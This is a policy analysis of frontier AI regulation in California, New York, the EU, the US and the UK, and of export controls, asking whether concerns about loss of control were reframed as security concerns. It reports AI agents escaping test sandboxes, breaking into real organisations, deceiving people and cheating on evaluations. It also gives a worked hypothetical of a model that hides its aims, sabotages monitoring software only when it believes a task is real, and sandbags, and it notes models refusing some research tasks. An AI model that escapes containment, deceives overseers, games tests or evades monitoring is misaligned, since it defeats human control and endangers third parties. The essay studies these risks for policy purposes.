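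A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

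The duties on internal use are the best evidence that the third clause has an effect. Members of the public cannot misuse a model they cannot access, so a law concerned only with misuse could have imposed duties only from release onward. Thieves or employees might misuse an unreleased model, but the reference to getting around oversight covers more than misuse by them.

However, the developer decides what its framework says. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law's minimum was "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Brookings describes the law as a decision to rely on disclosure rather than restrict what models can do. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, adds that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney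 general's suspicions.

Singer and colleagues (2026) defend the approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They argue that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. On their view, SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws by letting companies design their own precautions and giving officials the means to check them. That defence depends heavily on incident reports, from which the state should learn when a precaution has failed.

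### An escape that nobody had to report

The break-in at Hugging Face tested the reporting duty in the law's first year. For its hacking test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop such attacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one internal service that fetched software from outside. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

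SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state said that this incident did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- somebody obtains or tampers with a model's weights, and death or injury results;
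- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a loss of control causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The first state law to define a reportable loss of control did not clearly cover the best-known example, which happened during an OpenAI evaluation. Nobody died or was hurt, so it was not the first or third kind of incident, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of $1 billion, which the second kind requires. KQED reports that the law also excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text is less clear on this, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself. But the fourth kind also requires deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe,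 so a company could easily conclude that it had nothing to report.

A threshold of death or injury suits weapons better than loss of control. Once a pathogen is loose, its victims are what matter, but a model's escape, even if it hurts nobody, shows that its developer's safeguards do not work. A critic could therefore say that the law's drafters thought of loss of control as a kind of terrorist attack. If so, this would be distortion in the full sense, because the wording would have caused the law to miss escapes that hurt nobody.

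The evidence points more towards industry pressure. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill, and KQED reports that legislators softened it to overcome the industry's objections. Wiener told KQED in July that the law was still strong and the work was not finished. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

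### New York's RAISE Act

New York is a better comparison because its legislature began with much the same fears and a broader reporting requirement. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required companies to report an event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including harm from a model's autonomous behaviour. Companies could not have waited for an injury, so the Hugging Face break-in might well have qualified.

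Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and uses California's definitions, including the threshold of death or bodily injury for a loss of control. The final version also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Lawmakers narrowed the act by negotiating over its duties, without having to change the danger it addressed.

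California's findings name loss of control, while the matching sentence in New York's findings ends at "catastrophic risks" and names no examples. In this case, at least, leaving the phrase out of the preamble did not weaken the operative clauses, which are the same in both states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

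In some respects New York's law is stronger. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules and recovers its costs from large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These provisions are not yet in force, since the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

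### Enforcement in California

California has come closer to enforcing the duties it places on AI developers. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. After the Hugging Face incident, Attorney General Bonta began a formal investigation, and in late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

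The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 15 November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports accusations of deceptive safety claims and public nuisance, a legal idea far older than any AI statute. The suit was three weeks old in early December, so it had not yet settled what SB 53's clause on control requires.

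### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, separate from weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The European duties go further than the American ones. A developer that signs the code agrees to assess each of the four risks and to continue developing or release the model only if each is acceptable. The developer makes that judgement itself and reports it to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the act's underlying duties are binding, and a company that refuses to sign has to show that it meets them some other way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. In the four months since, it does not appear to have penalised anyone over loss of control.

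Defenders of reframing have to explain how Europe made its rules without it. They can say that the AI Act gave the code's drafters a general power to deal with systemic risk, so they did not need a defence statute, and that experts writing a code do not have to win a vote in a legislature. But the act itself had to pass a legislature, and its rules for general-purpose models met serious resistance. Kraus recounts that France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed them in late 2023 and proposed self-regulation instead. The three governments were worried about how European companies would fare in global competition, and renaming the risks would not have removed that worry.

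### Did any of it last?

Critics of reframing also argue that justifying a rule by a different concern builds no lasting support for the original one. People who back a reporting rule because they fear pathogens have no particular reason to defend its clause on AI control when a new government rewrites the rule.

Federal policy since January 2025 supports them. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which brought back some tasks similar to those in the 2023 order he had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new order asks companies to voluntarily let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials decide which models to cover by testing their cyber capabilities. The criteria no longer include weapons or evasion of control, which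 were in the 2023 definition. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security. The new order still addresses cyberattack, one of the reasons the clause on control was included in the 2023 order, but it omits the clause itself.

(Some concern about control remains. A presidential memorandum signed three days later tells national security agencies to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That applies to what the government uses, not to what companies build.)

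Other products of the same period outlived the 2023 order. The government's testing institute opened in November 2023 and survived under a new name, CAISI, though with a narrower mission that included protecting American companies from foreign regulation. Its survival does not show that its tests help guard against loss of control. California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts had introduced similar bills. The states acted despite federal hostility. In December 2025 President Trump issued an order, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

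CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three state laws may become a national standard in practice, because companies are likely to follow the strictest common rule wherever they operate.

Whether these measures survived is weak evidence for either side, because their legal form explains much of the outcome. A new president can revoke an old executive order with a signature, but removing a state law takes a state legislature, a court or Congress. If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule in 2024, the next administration would have needed a separate procedure to withdraw it.

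The 2023 order also contained long passages on workers' rights, discrimination and equity, which Republicans disliked far more than its sections on weapons. Its repeal is therefore weak evidence against security arguments, which were the part of the order that later returned. The survival of SB 53 is equally weak evidence for reframing, because the law's findings explicitly mention loss of control.

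What happened in California after July 2026 bears more directly on the question. In August OpenAI itself asked the state to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that the state should:

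- set baseline standards itself, and require independent testing during training as well as before and after release;
- have the power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency;
- have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Such a cap would be a development limit, and the announcement openly cites loss of human control as a reason for acting. Defenders of reframing can argue that their strategy worked, because a modest law first gave the Office of Emergency Services a role in frontier AI, and the state then consulted that office when it wrote the stronger proposals. Critics can answer that California made those proposals only after dozens of incidents in which models escaped from testing environments, and that the 2024 bill would already have required developers to be able to shut their models down.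 Both accounts fit the dates. The escapes probably mattered more than either strategy, and the proposals are not yet law.

### Success or token inclusion?

Deleting the third clause of the 2023 order's definition, which concerned models that could evade control, would have changed almost none of the order's duties. For the time being, the order used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models it covered. Both state laws use the same threshold, so a model's ability to evade control did not bring its developer under any of the three. The interim duty to report tests of self-replication was useful, but it was in a different section and would have remained. The third clause was largely symbolic, though it did put the idea of models evading control into official language. California's drafters may have learned from it, but the similarity between the order's list and California's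 does not prove that they did.

Deleting the clause on evading control from SB 53 or the RAISE Act would matter more. Developers could then leave such evasion out of their frameworks unless it involved a weapon or an unsupervised crime, and their assessments of internal use would cover less, so these clauses are a partial success. The matching provision on incidents has so far been token, since an escape that made national news led to no required report. Deleting loss of control from the EU's code would remove one of four full assessments, so its inclusion there is substantial, at least on paper.

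The duties are thus strongest where drafters named loss of control most plainly, and weakest where they included it as a third kind of national security risk. This pattern doesn't establish that plain wording caused the stronger duties, because the EU had a general AI statute and the White House had a law from 1950, and that difference could account for most of the pattern. The American texts do show that reframing can easily get a clause on control into law, but what the clause requires depends more on the industry and the available legal powers.

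From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. These summaries can be used to check the state's incident provision. If dozens of escapes occur in a year and that year's summary includes no loss of control, the provision's threshold is too high.

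## Do government misuse tests miss loss of control?

The 2023 American order left companies to run their own tests and report the results. By the end of the year, the American and British governments had also opened offices to test frontier models themselves. Critics of reframing say these offices look for the wrong thing, and they are right that a misuse test doesn't measure loss of control. Whether reframing led governments to rely on such tests is a separate question. Both offices changed their names in 2025 and have since taken different directions.

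### How a misuse test works

Testers start from a particular harm, such as a novice making a biological weapon, and choose a task to stand in for it. They can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they might ask for a written plan, or for laboratory work on a harmless organism. As in the invented bioweapons law, they compare novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine, because a model that repeats what any library holds adds little danger. Testers call the gap between the groups "uplift". If it exceeds a threshold, ideally one they set beforehand, the developer should add safeguards or hold the model back.

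Hacking tests often don't use volunteers. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes its "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent works alone through many steps towards a goal such as finding protected data. Testers can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the most a model could do for a capable attacker. A low score can still mislead, because testers usually cap how much computing an agent may use, and UK AISI found that raising the cap changes how hard a task the agent can solve.

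Here too, the tester supplies the harmful aim, so the score is weak evidence of what an agent would do with other kinds of instructions.

### How a test for misalignment differs

Testing for misalignment means finding out what a model will do when it has the chance to misbehave. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, published in November 2025, calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what a model can do. The British testers had three Anthropic models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them safety research tasks that would change the behaviour and autonomy of future models. They did not give the models a harmful goal, but a model inclined to protect its successors from such changes could insert a bug into the work, and the testers counted how often this happened.

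The main difficulty is that models can often detect when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. UK AISI therefore built software that imitates a coding agent at work inside a company. To check how realistic the software was, the testers used it to run tasks taken from their own staff's everyday use of Claude, Anthropic's model. The models couldn't reliably distinguish those runs from the real ones, so the setting was convincing. But they could still pick out the alignment scenarios when asked, because the tasks themselves looked like tests.

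None of the three models sabotaged anything, though two of them often refused to do some of the research. AISI called this encouraging but added that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which the method could miss.

### Two invented models

Suppose a government tests two new models. One is excellent at biology and does whatever its user asks. The other is poor at biology, but during training it acquired its own aim of keeping later models free of human oversight, which it hides.

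For the misuse test, the government recruits 100 novices for each group and classifies a model as dangerous if it at least doubles the number of workable plans for a weapon. Six novices produce a workable plan with only a search engine, compared with 30 using the obedient model and 7 using the deceptive model. The obedient model therefore fails, while the deceptive model passes and can be released by its developer without further safeguards.

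For the misalignment test, each model works through 200 simulated research tasks, each of which offers a chance to sabotage a program that monitors AI systems. The obedient model never does. The deceptive model sabotages the program in one in ten of the tasks it believes are real. If it never suspects a test, the testers should see about 20 acts of sabotage and will almost certainly notice. But if it recognises 95 per cent of the tasks as tests and behaves well in those, the testers should expect to see only one, and they have a more than one in three chance of seeing none and clearing the model.

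The misuse test thus detects the obedient model, and the misalignment test, with luck, detects the deceptive one. A government that ran only the misuse test would misdirect its safeguards, because vetting customers and filtering their questions makes the obedient model much safer but does almost nothing about the deceptive one.

Deception can also spoil a misuse test. A model that sandbags, or does badly on purpose, looks harmless on any measure of skill. UK AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in 2025. If the second model had been good at biology but had hidden it, the novices' results could have looked the same.

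### The American testing body

The US AI Safety Institute began work inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In April 2024 it agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart, UK AISI. According to UK AISI, the two institutes evaluated OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet late that year, before their release.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quoted Lutnick's complaint that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security". He too was alleging reframing,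 but he thought it hid a wish to regulate and censor, not a concern about AGI. Yet the office kept its national security tests when it dropped "safety" from its name.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the office's current mandate. The office took that name in 2026, after the administration adopted the term "super intelligence". It is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is also to assess foreign systems, including the possibility of "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in those made by adversaries. The page does not mention loss of control.

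Officials could probably test for misalignment under this mandate, but it doesn't require them to. The phrase "such as" means the three examples are not a complete list. "Demonstrable" would have been a high bar for loss of control in 2025, when the evidence came mostly from laboratory scenarios, but agents have since broken into real companies without being instructed to. CAISI staff already look for covert behaviour in Chinese models, and their methods would presumably work on American ones.

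CAISI kept testing models well into 2026. In May it signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release, as the consultancy EY noted. It assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and in July it published a joint assessment with UK AISI of how well another model, Kimi K3, can hack. It has also written about AI agents that cheat on tests, a topic closer to misalignment. It then stopped publishing, and ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking why in August.

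By then CAISI had been losing leaders for months. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Around April Lutnick also invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage CAISI jointly with the Commerce Department. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce. In November former officials told ABC News that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass AI companies,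 while others think the move might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

This history gives little support to the claim that reframing AGI concerns distorted policy. Lutnick's stated reasons for the new name were innovation and hostility to regulation, and there is no evidence that concern about AGI motivated the new mandate. CAISI's $10 million budget, the turnover of its directors and the administration's dislike of the word "safety" are more plausible explanations for what it leaves out.

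### Britain's version

UK AISI's change of name is the best evidence against the idea that a security label narrows a safety office's work, even though it should have been the clearest example of such narrowing.

The UK's AI Safety Institute had both misuse and loss of control on its agenda from the start. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, put both "AI safety and security" in scope. The institute said it initially planned to test systems that act with some independence online, including their ability to copy themselves and deceive people. It therefore had work on loss of control that could be cut when ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025.

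The office did not drop it. In March 2025, a month after the renaming, UK AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". Over the following 18 months its staff published:

- a set of tests for whether a model can replicate itself (April 2025)
- software for experiments in AI control, which means keeping a model safe even if it is misaligned (October 2025)
- a test of whether agents can break out of the sealed environments that hold them (March 2026)
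- an updated method for testing whether models would sabotage safety research (April 2026)
- a finding that models cheated in every one of the office's hacking evaluations (July 2026)

UK AISI also funds research elsewhere through the Alignment Project, which it runs with outside partners. In February 2026, the programme announced its first 60 grants and put its total funding at £27 million. That is more than three times CAISI's $10 million, although CAISI's figure is a yearly allocation, while the £27 million is a running total that includes money from the partners as well as British taxpayers. All of the Alignment Project's funding goes to the kind of research that critics say a security framing crowds out.

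The Center for AI Policy's 2025 warning that a security office would look only at who the pilot is has therefore not come true in Britain. The new name may have protected the alignment work by making the office sound like part of national defence, but I put more weight on the office's staff and money than on either name. The work began under the old name, and the office had a much larger budget than its American counterpart and a technical team that had specialised in these problems.

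### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 made hacking ability the federal government's official measure of a dangerous model. Its text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and a threshold on them.
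2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners that get the model early.

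Every step that involves a company is voluntary, and the order specifies that it cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cited Politico. The administration shelved a draft after White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation, according to EY.

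The rest of the order shows that early access is meant to let defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers get an equally good model. Agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and a new clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. A month's head start is useful for that purpose. Early access would be poorly suited to dealing with a misaligned model, since giving such a model to hospitals and banks early would spread the danger.

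The order names no model, but Claude Mythos Preview very probably prompted it. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 as a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, and said it had already found thousands. The company judged it too dangerous to release to the public. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, from the personal newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), traces the order directly to that announcement. A newsletter is weak evidence of a president's motives, but the order came two months after the announcement and closely fits it, including in giving trusted partners access before the public.

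If so, the order isn't a reframed AGI policy, because officials designed it to address hacking, which was their stated concern. A critic can still object that they learned only half of what they could have from Mythos. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points to Anthropic's own account of the model's alignment. Anthropic had added a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company, yet the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that tests before deployment remain necessary but cannot be the main means of control, and that developers also need staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The order contains nothing comparable for a developer's internal use.

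### A secret framework

The White House met its 1 August deadline. The tests measure offensive hacking ability, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official would not immediately say what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

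The arrangement was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner calls it "de facto" licensing. Companies had a reason not to treat the invitation as purely optional, since the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models ten days after the order. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, the NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part.

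There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret, since developers could train for a published hacking test and attackers might get ideas from it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the testers record how a model behaves or only how well it hacks. The order mentions only "advanced cyber capabilities".

### Agents that attacked real organisations

The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Unlike the OpenAI agent that reached Hugging Face, Anthropic's models did not have to break through a barrier to get online. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

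Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth, from January. The company first described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet they had reached was simulated. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgement and found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers replayed parts of that episode with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

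Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence, and it thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

On 28 July, security staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut the tests down within about an hour. Agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by an OpenAI model. Some involved deceiving people, which no one had told the agents to do. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so this was not an escape. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

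### Would a hacking test have helped?

The models' hacking skill surprised nobody, because the exercise was meant to measure it. But the test environments were badly secured, nobody watched the tests closely enough, and the models continued when they should have stopped. A score on a classified benchmark doesn't measure any of these failures.

Anthropic's later experiments bring out the difference between skill and conduct. The company rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while its successor Mythos 5.1 and another new model, Claude Opus 5, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The successor is presumably no worse at hacking, so a hacking test would rank the two models about equally, or put the better-behaved one higher on the scale of danger. (Anthropic is cautious about how far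 results from a simulation carry over to the real world.)

The order's timing is also a problem. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model, and another was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A 30-day window before release to partners does not cover a model that its developer never plans to release, and it opens too late for one that goes wrong during development. The order's section on crime does not fill this gap, because it directs prosecutors to prioritize people who use AI to break into computers, and in these incidents no person had meant to break into anything.

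Still, a hacking test exposed the behaviour. UK AISI learned that agents would deceive strangers by putting them in a demanding cyber range and reading the records of what they did. By late September it had built a new evaluation based on this finding. UK AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out one kind of unsanctioned attack more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The agency had moved from testing for misuse to testing for misalignment in two months, with the same equipment and much the same staff. This is good evidence for the defenders' claim that an office built for one risk can adapt to another. But it depended on having staff who knew what to look for, and an agency that recorded only whether the agent reached its target would have missed the deception.

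### The case for testing misuse anyway

Officials who focus on hacking can point out that it is one ingredient of loss of control. A model that can't break through security controls won't escape, whatever its aims. Safety researchers call the formal version of this argument an inability case, in which a developer shows that a model is too weak to do the harm in question. In 2024, UK AISI published a template for an inability case about hacking. A misuse test can therefore rule out loss of control for a weak model without anyone having to work out what the model would choose to do.

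But developers can't use this argument for strong models. A covered frontier model has by definition crossed the government's threshold for hacking, so its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. The order's tests end at that point. The threshold could sensibly be used to trigger alignment tests and tighter monitoring, which the order allows but doesn't require.

Another defence is that governments should do what only they can do. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers and weapons programmes that companies do not, and UK AISI has cited this expertise as an advantage of state testing. On this view, the NSA should test for hacking and leave alignment to the developers, who know their models best. The argument is good for the NSA but weaker for CAISI, whose own evaluations are unclassified. It also assumes that developers can be relied on to find misalignment.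 Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its incidents, and that its first public explanation was too generous to its models. Outside testers can help find misalignment without classified information, and Anthropic has brought in METR, an independent research group, to investigate.

The hardest objection to answer is that alignment tests are not ready. UK AISI called them "nascent" in 2025, and Anthropic still considers building tests that predict how a model will behave in use an open research problem. If a government made release depend on such a test, it would sometimes clear a deceptive model and give its developer a certificate, as in the invented example. That is a strong reason not to set a pass mark for alignment, but it doesn't count against running the tests, publishing the results or paying researchers to improve them, all of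 which Britain does under the label of security. CAISI could do the same under its existing agreements, though probably not much of it on $10 million a year.

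## Do export controls address the risks of AGI?

Export controls govern only who may receive a technology, whereas government testing offices at least examine the model itself. The United States has applied export controls to advanced chips since October 2022, and it applied them to two finished Anthropic models for 18 days in June 2026. Chip controls can slow a rival country's AI development, but they do less to stop AI from spreading to many different actors, and they have no direct effect on a misaligned model in an American laboratory.

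### From chips to capability

To train a frontier model, a developer links thousands of specialised chips in a data centre and runs them together for weeks or months. The total computation is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the length of the run. Under the scaling laws that impressed Buchanan's group, more computation makes a model more capable. A developer that planned to run 10,000 chips for three months but can get only 2,500 has to run them for a year or accept a quarter of the computation.

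Developers can get round a restriction at each step. A company that can't buy chips may smuggle them, buy domestic ones or rent some in another country. It can also get more capability from the same computation by improving its training methods, or by distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. A government therefore has several places to act, with different effects:

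| Where the control acts | A rival country's progress | Spread to many actors | Misalignment in American labs (direct effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slows the rival until it smuggles chips or makes its own | Makes large-scale training harder, but only in restricted countries | None |
| Rented computing power | Closes a way round the limits on chip sales | Keeps large customers from restricted countries off the best chips, but not small ones | None |
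| Finished models | Denies the rival the model's help, and its answers for distillation | Keeps out foreign users, but not domestic ones | None |

Restricting chip sales to China does not directly make American models less likely to develop aims of their own. The indirect effects could raise or lower the risk. A secure lead might reduce the pressure on American developers to rush. But Nvidia's supply is limited, and the chips it can't sell in China may go to American laboratories, which can then build more capable models sooner.

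Export controls do more to address misalignment abroad. If a Chinese company would otherwise build a misaligned AGI, a shortage of chips delays it. The value of that delay depends partly on how careful Chinese developers are. According to Lawfare, a registration system already requires them to document their training data, pass benchmarks covering 31 safety risks and file plans for handling forbidden output. But those benchmarks test content, so a model could pass them all and still resist being shut down.

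Export law is poorly suited to limiting the spread of advanced AI because it restricts access by country. The chip controls don't apply to an American extremist who rents a few chips in the United States. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so once any developer publishes a capable model's weights, chip controls can do little to limit who uses it.

### What buying time is worth

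The best argument that chip controls make American AI safer is that a longer lead over rivals gives developers time to investigate safety problems. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for six months to find out why its newest model deceives its testers, while one that is only a month ahead would lose its lead by doing so.

Whether the time helps depends on several quantities, and some invented figures show how they interact. Suppose that:

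- controls set the rival back 12 months;
- the rival wins back 4 of those months by investing in its own chips and hurrying its research;
- American developers spend a quarter of the remaining 8 months on safety work that they would otherwise have skipped;
- resentment over the controls ends talks about shared safety tests, which would have been worth 3 months of such work.

The controls then produce 2 months of safety work but lose cooperation worth 3 months, for a net loss of one month. In general, the gain is *s*(*G* − *R*) − *C*, where *G* is the delay that the controls cause, *R* is the part of that delay the rival recovers, *s* is the share of the remaining lead that developers spend on safety, and *C* is the value of the lost cooperation. All but *s* are measured in months. On these figures, the controls help only if developers spend more than three-eighths of the remaining lead on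 safety. If they spend half, the controls gain a month. If the rival was never going to cooperate, *C* is zero, and spending a quarter of the lead on safety gains 2 months.

Counting the lead in months leaves out at least two factors. Safety work on nearly finished AGI may be worth more than the same work on today's models, which favours saving the lead until AGI is close. A rival that cuts corners to catch up also becomes more dangerous.

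Most of the disagreement about "buying time" is about what share of the lead developers would spend on alignment research, which chip controls do not determine. The Chatham House comment *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (WiredGov, 2026) describes the aim of current policy as slowing Chinese AI to give the United States more time "to advance domestic AI capabilities". If American developers use the time that way, someone who fears misalignment gains almost nothing from the lead, however long it is. A government could require developers to spend part of the lead on alignment research, but that would be a separate policy instrument.

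### Are export controls "AI safety"?

Some researchers who favour the controls describe them as AI safety. Zilan Qian objected in a post titled *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply on Substack, Qian argues that the label damages the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. Qian had seen American researchers present their work on export controls to Chinese nationals and expect them to support it or even help. Qian explains why Chinese nationals might not with the phrase "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's views depend on their position. A country that the United States has cut off from chips also has less reason to take American advice about safety.

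The complaint is that these researchers present a measure against China as one about AGI, the reverse of how an official might present a worry about AGI as one about China.

The reply accepts that the researchers behaved foolishly and traces their mistake to bad reasoning. They think that everyone wants to reduce existential risk, that the spread of AI increases it, and that export controls limit the spread, so everyone should support export controls. They overlook that people who agree that few should hold powerful AI still disagree about which few. Controls create winners and losers, and their supporters include China hawks and protectionists as well as people worried about extinction. According to the reply, having fewer holders still improves safety despite these conflicts.

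The reply also argues that containing China may not rule out cooperating with it. The US government and RAND work on controls, while different organisations, METR and Concordia (a group that works on AI safety in China), lead the engagement. Some engagement on safety frameworks succeeded while controls were in force. Chinese companies also have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe and don't need Western help to act on them.

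Qian thinks *C* in the calculation is large, while the reply treats it as small. The evidence is too thin to settle this, since the fact that some cooperation has happened under the controls doesn't show how much there would have been without them. But much of the disagreement isn't factual. Qian objects to what happens when Americans use a word, while the reply defends what the controls do, and both could be right. The reply also stretches "AI safety" to cover harms by users, such as mass surveillance, which makes it easier to count export controls as a safety measure.

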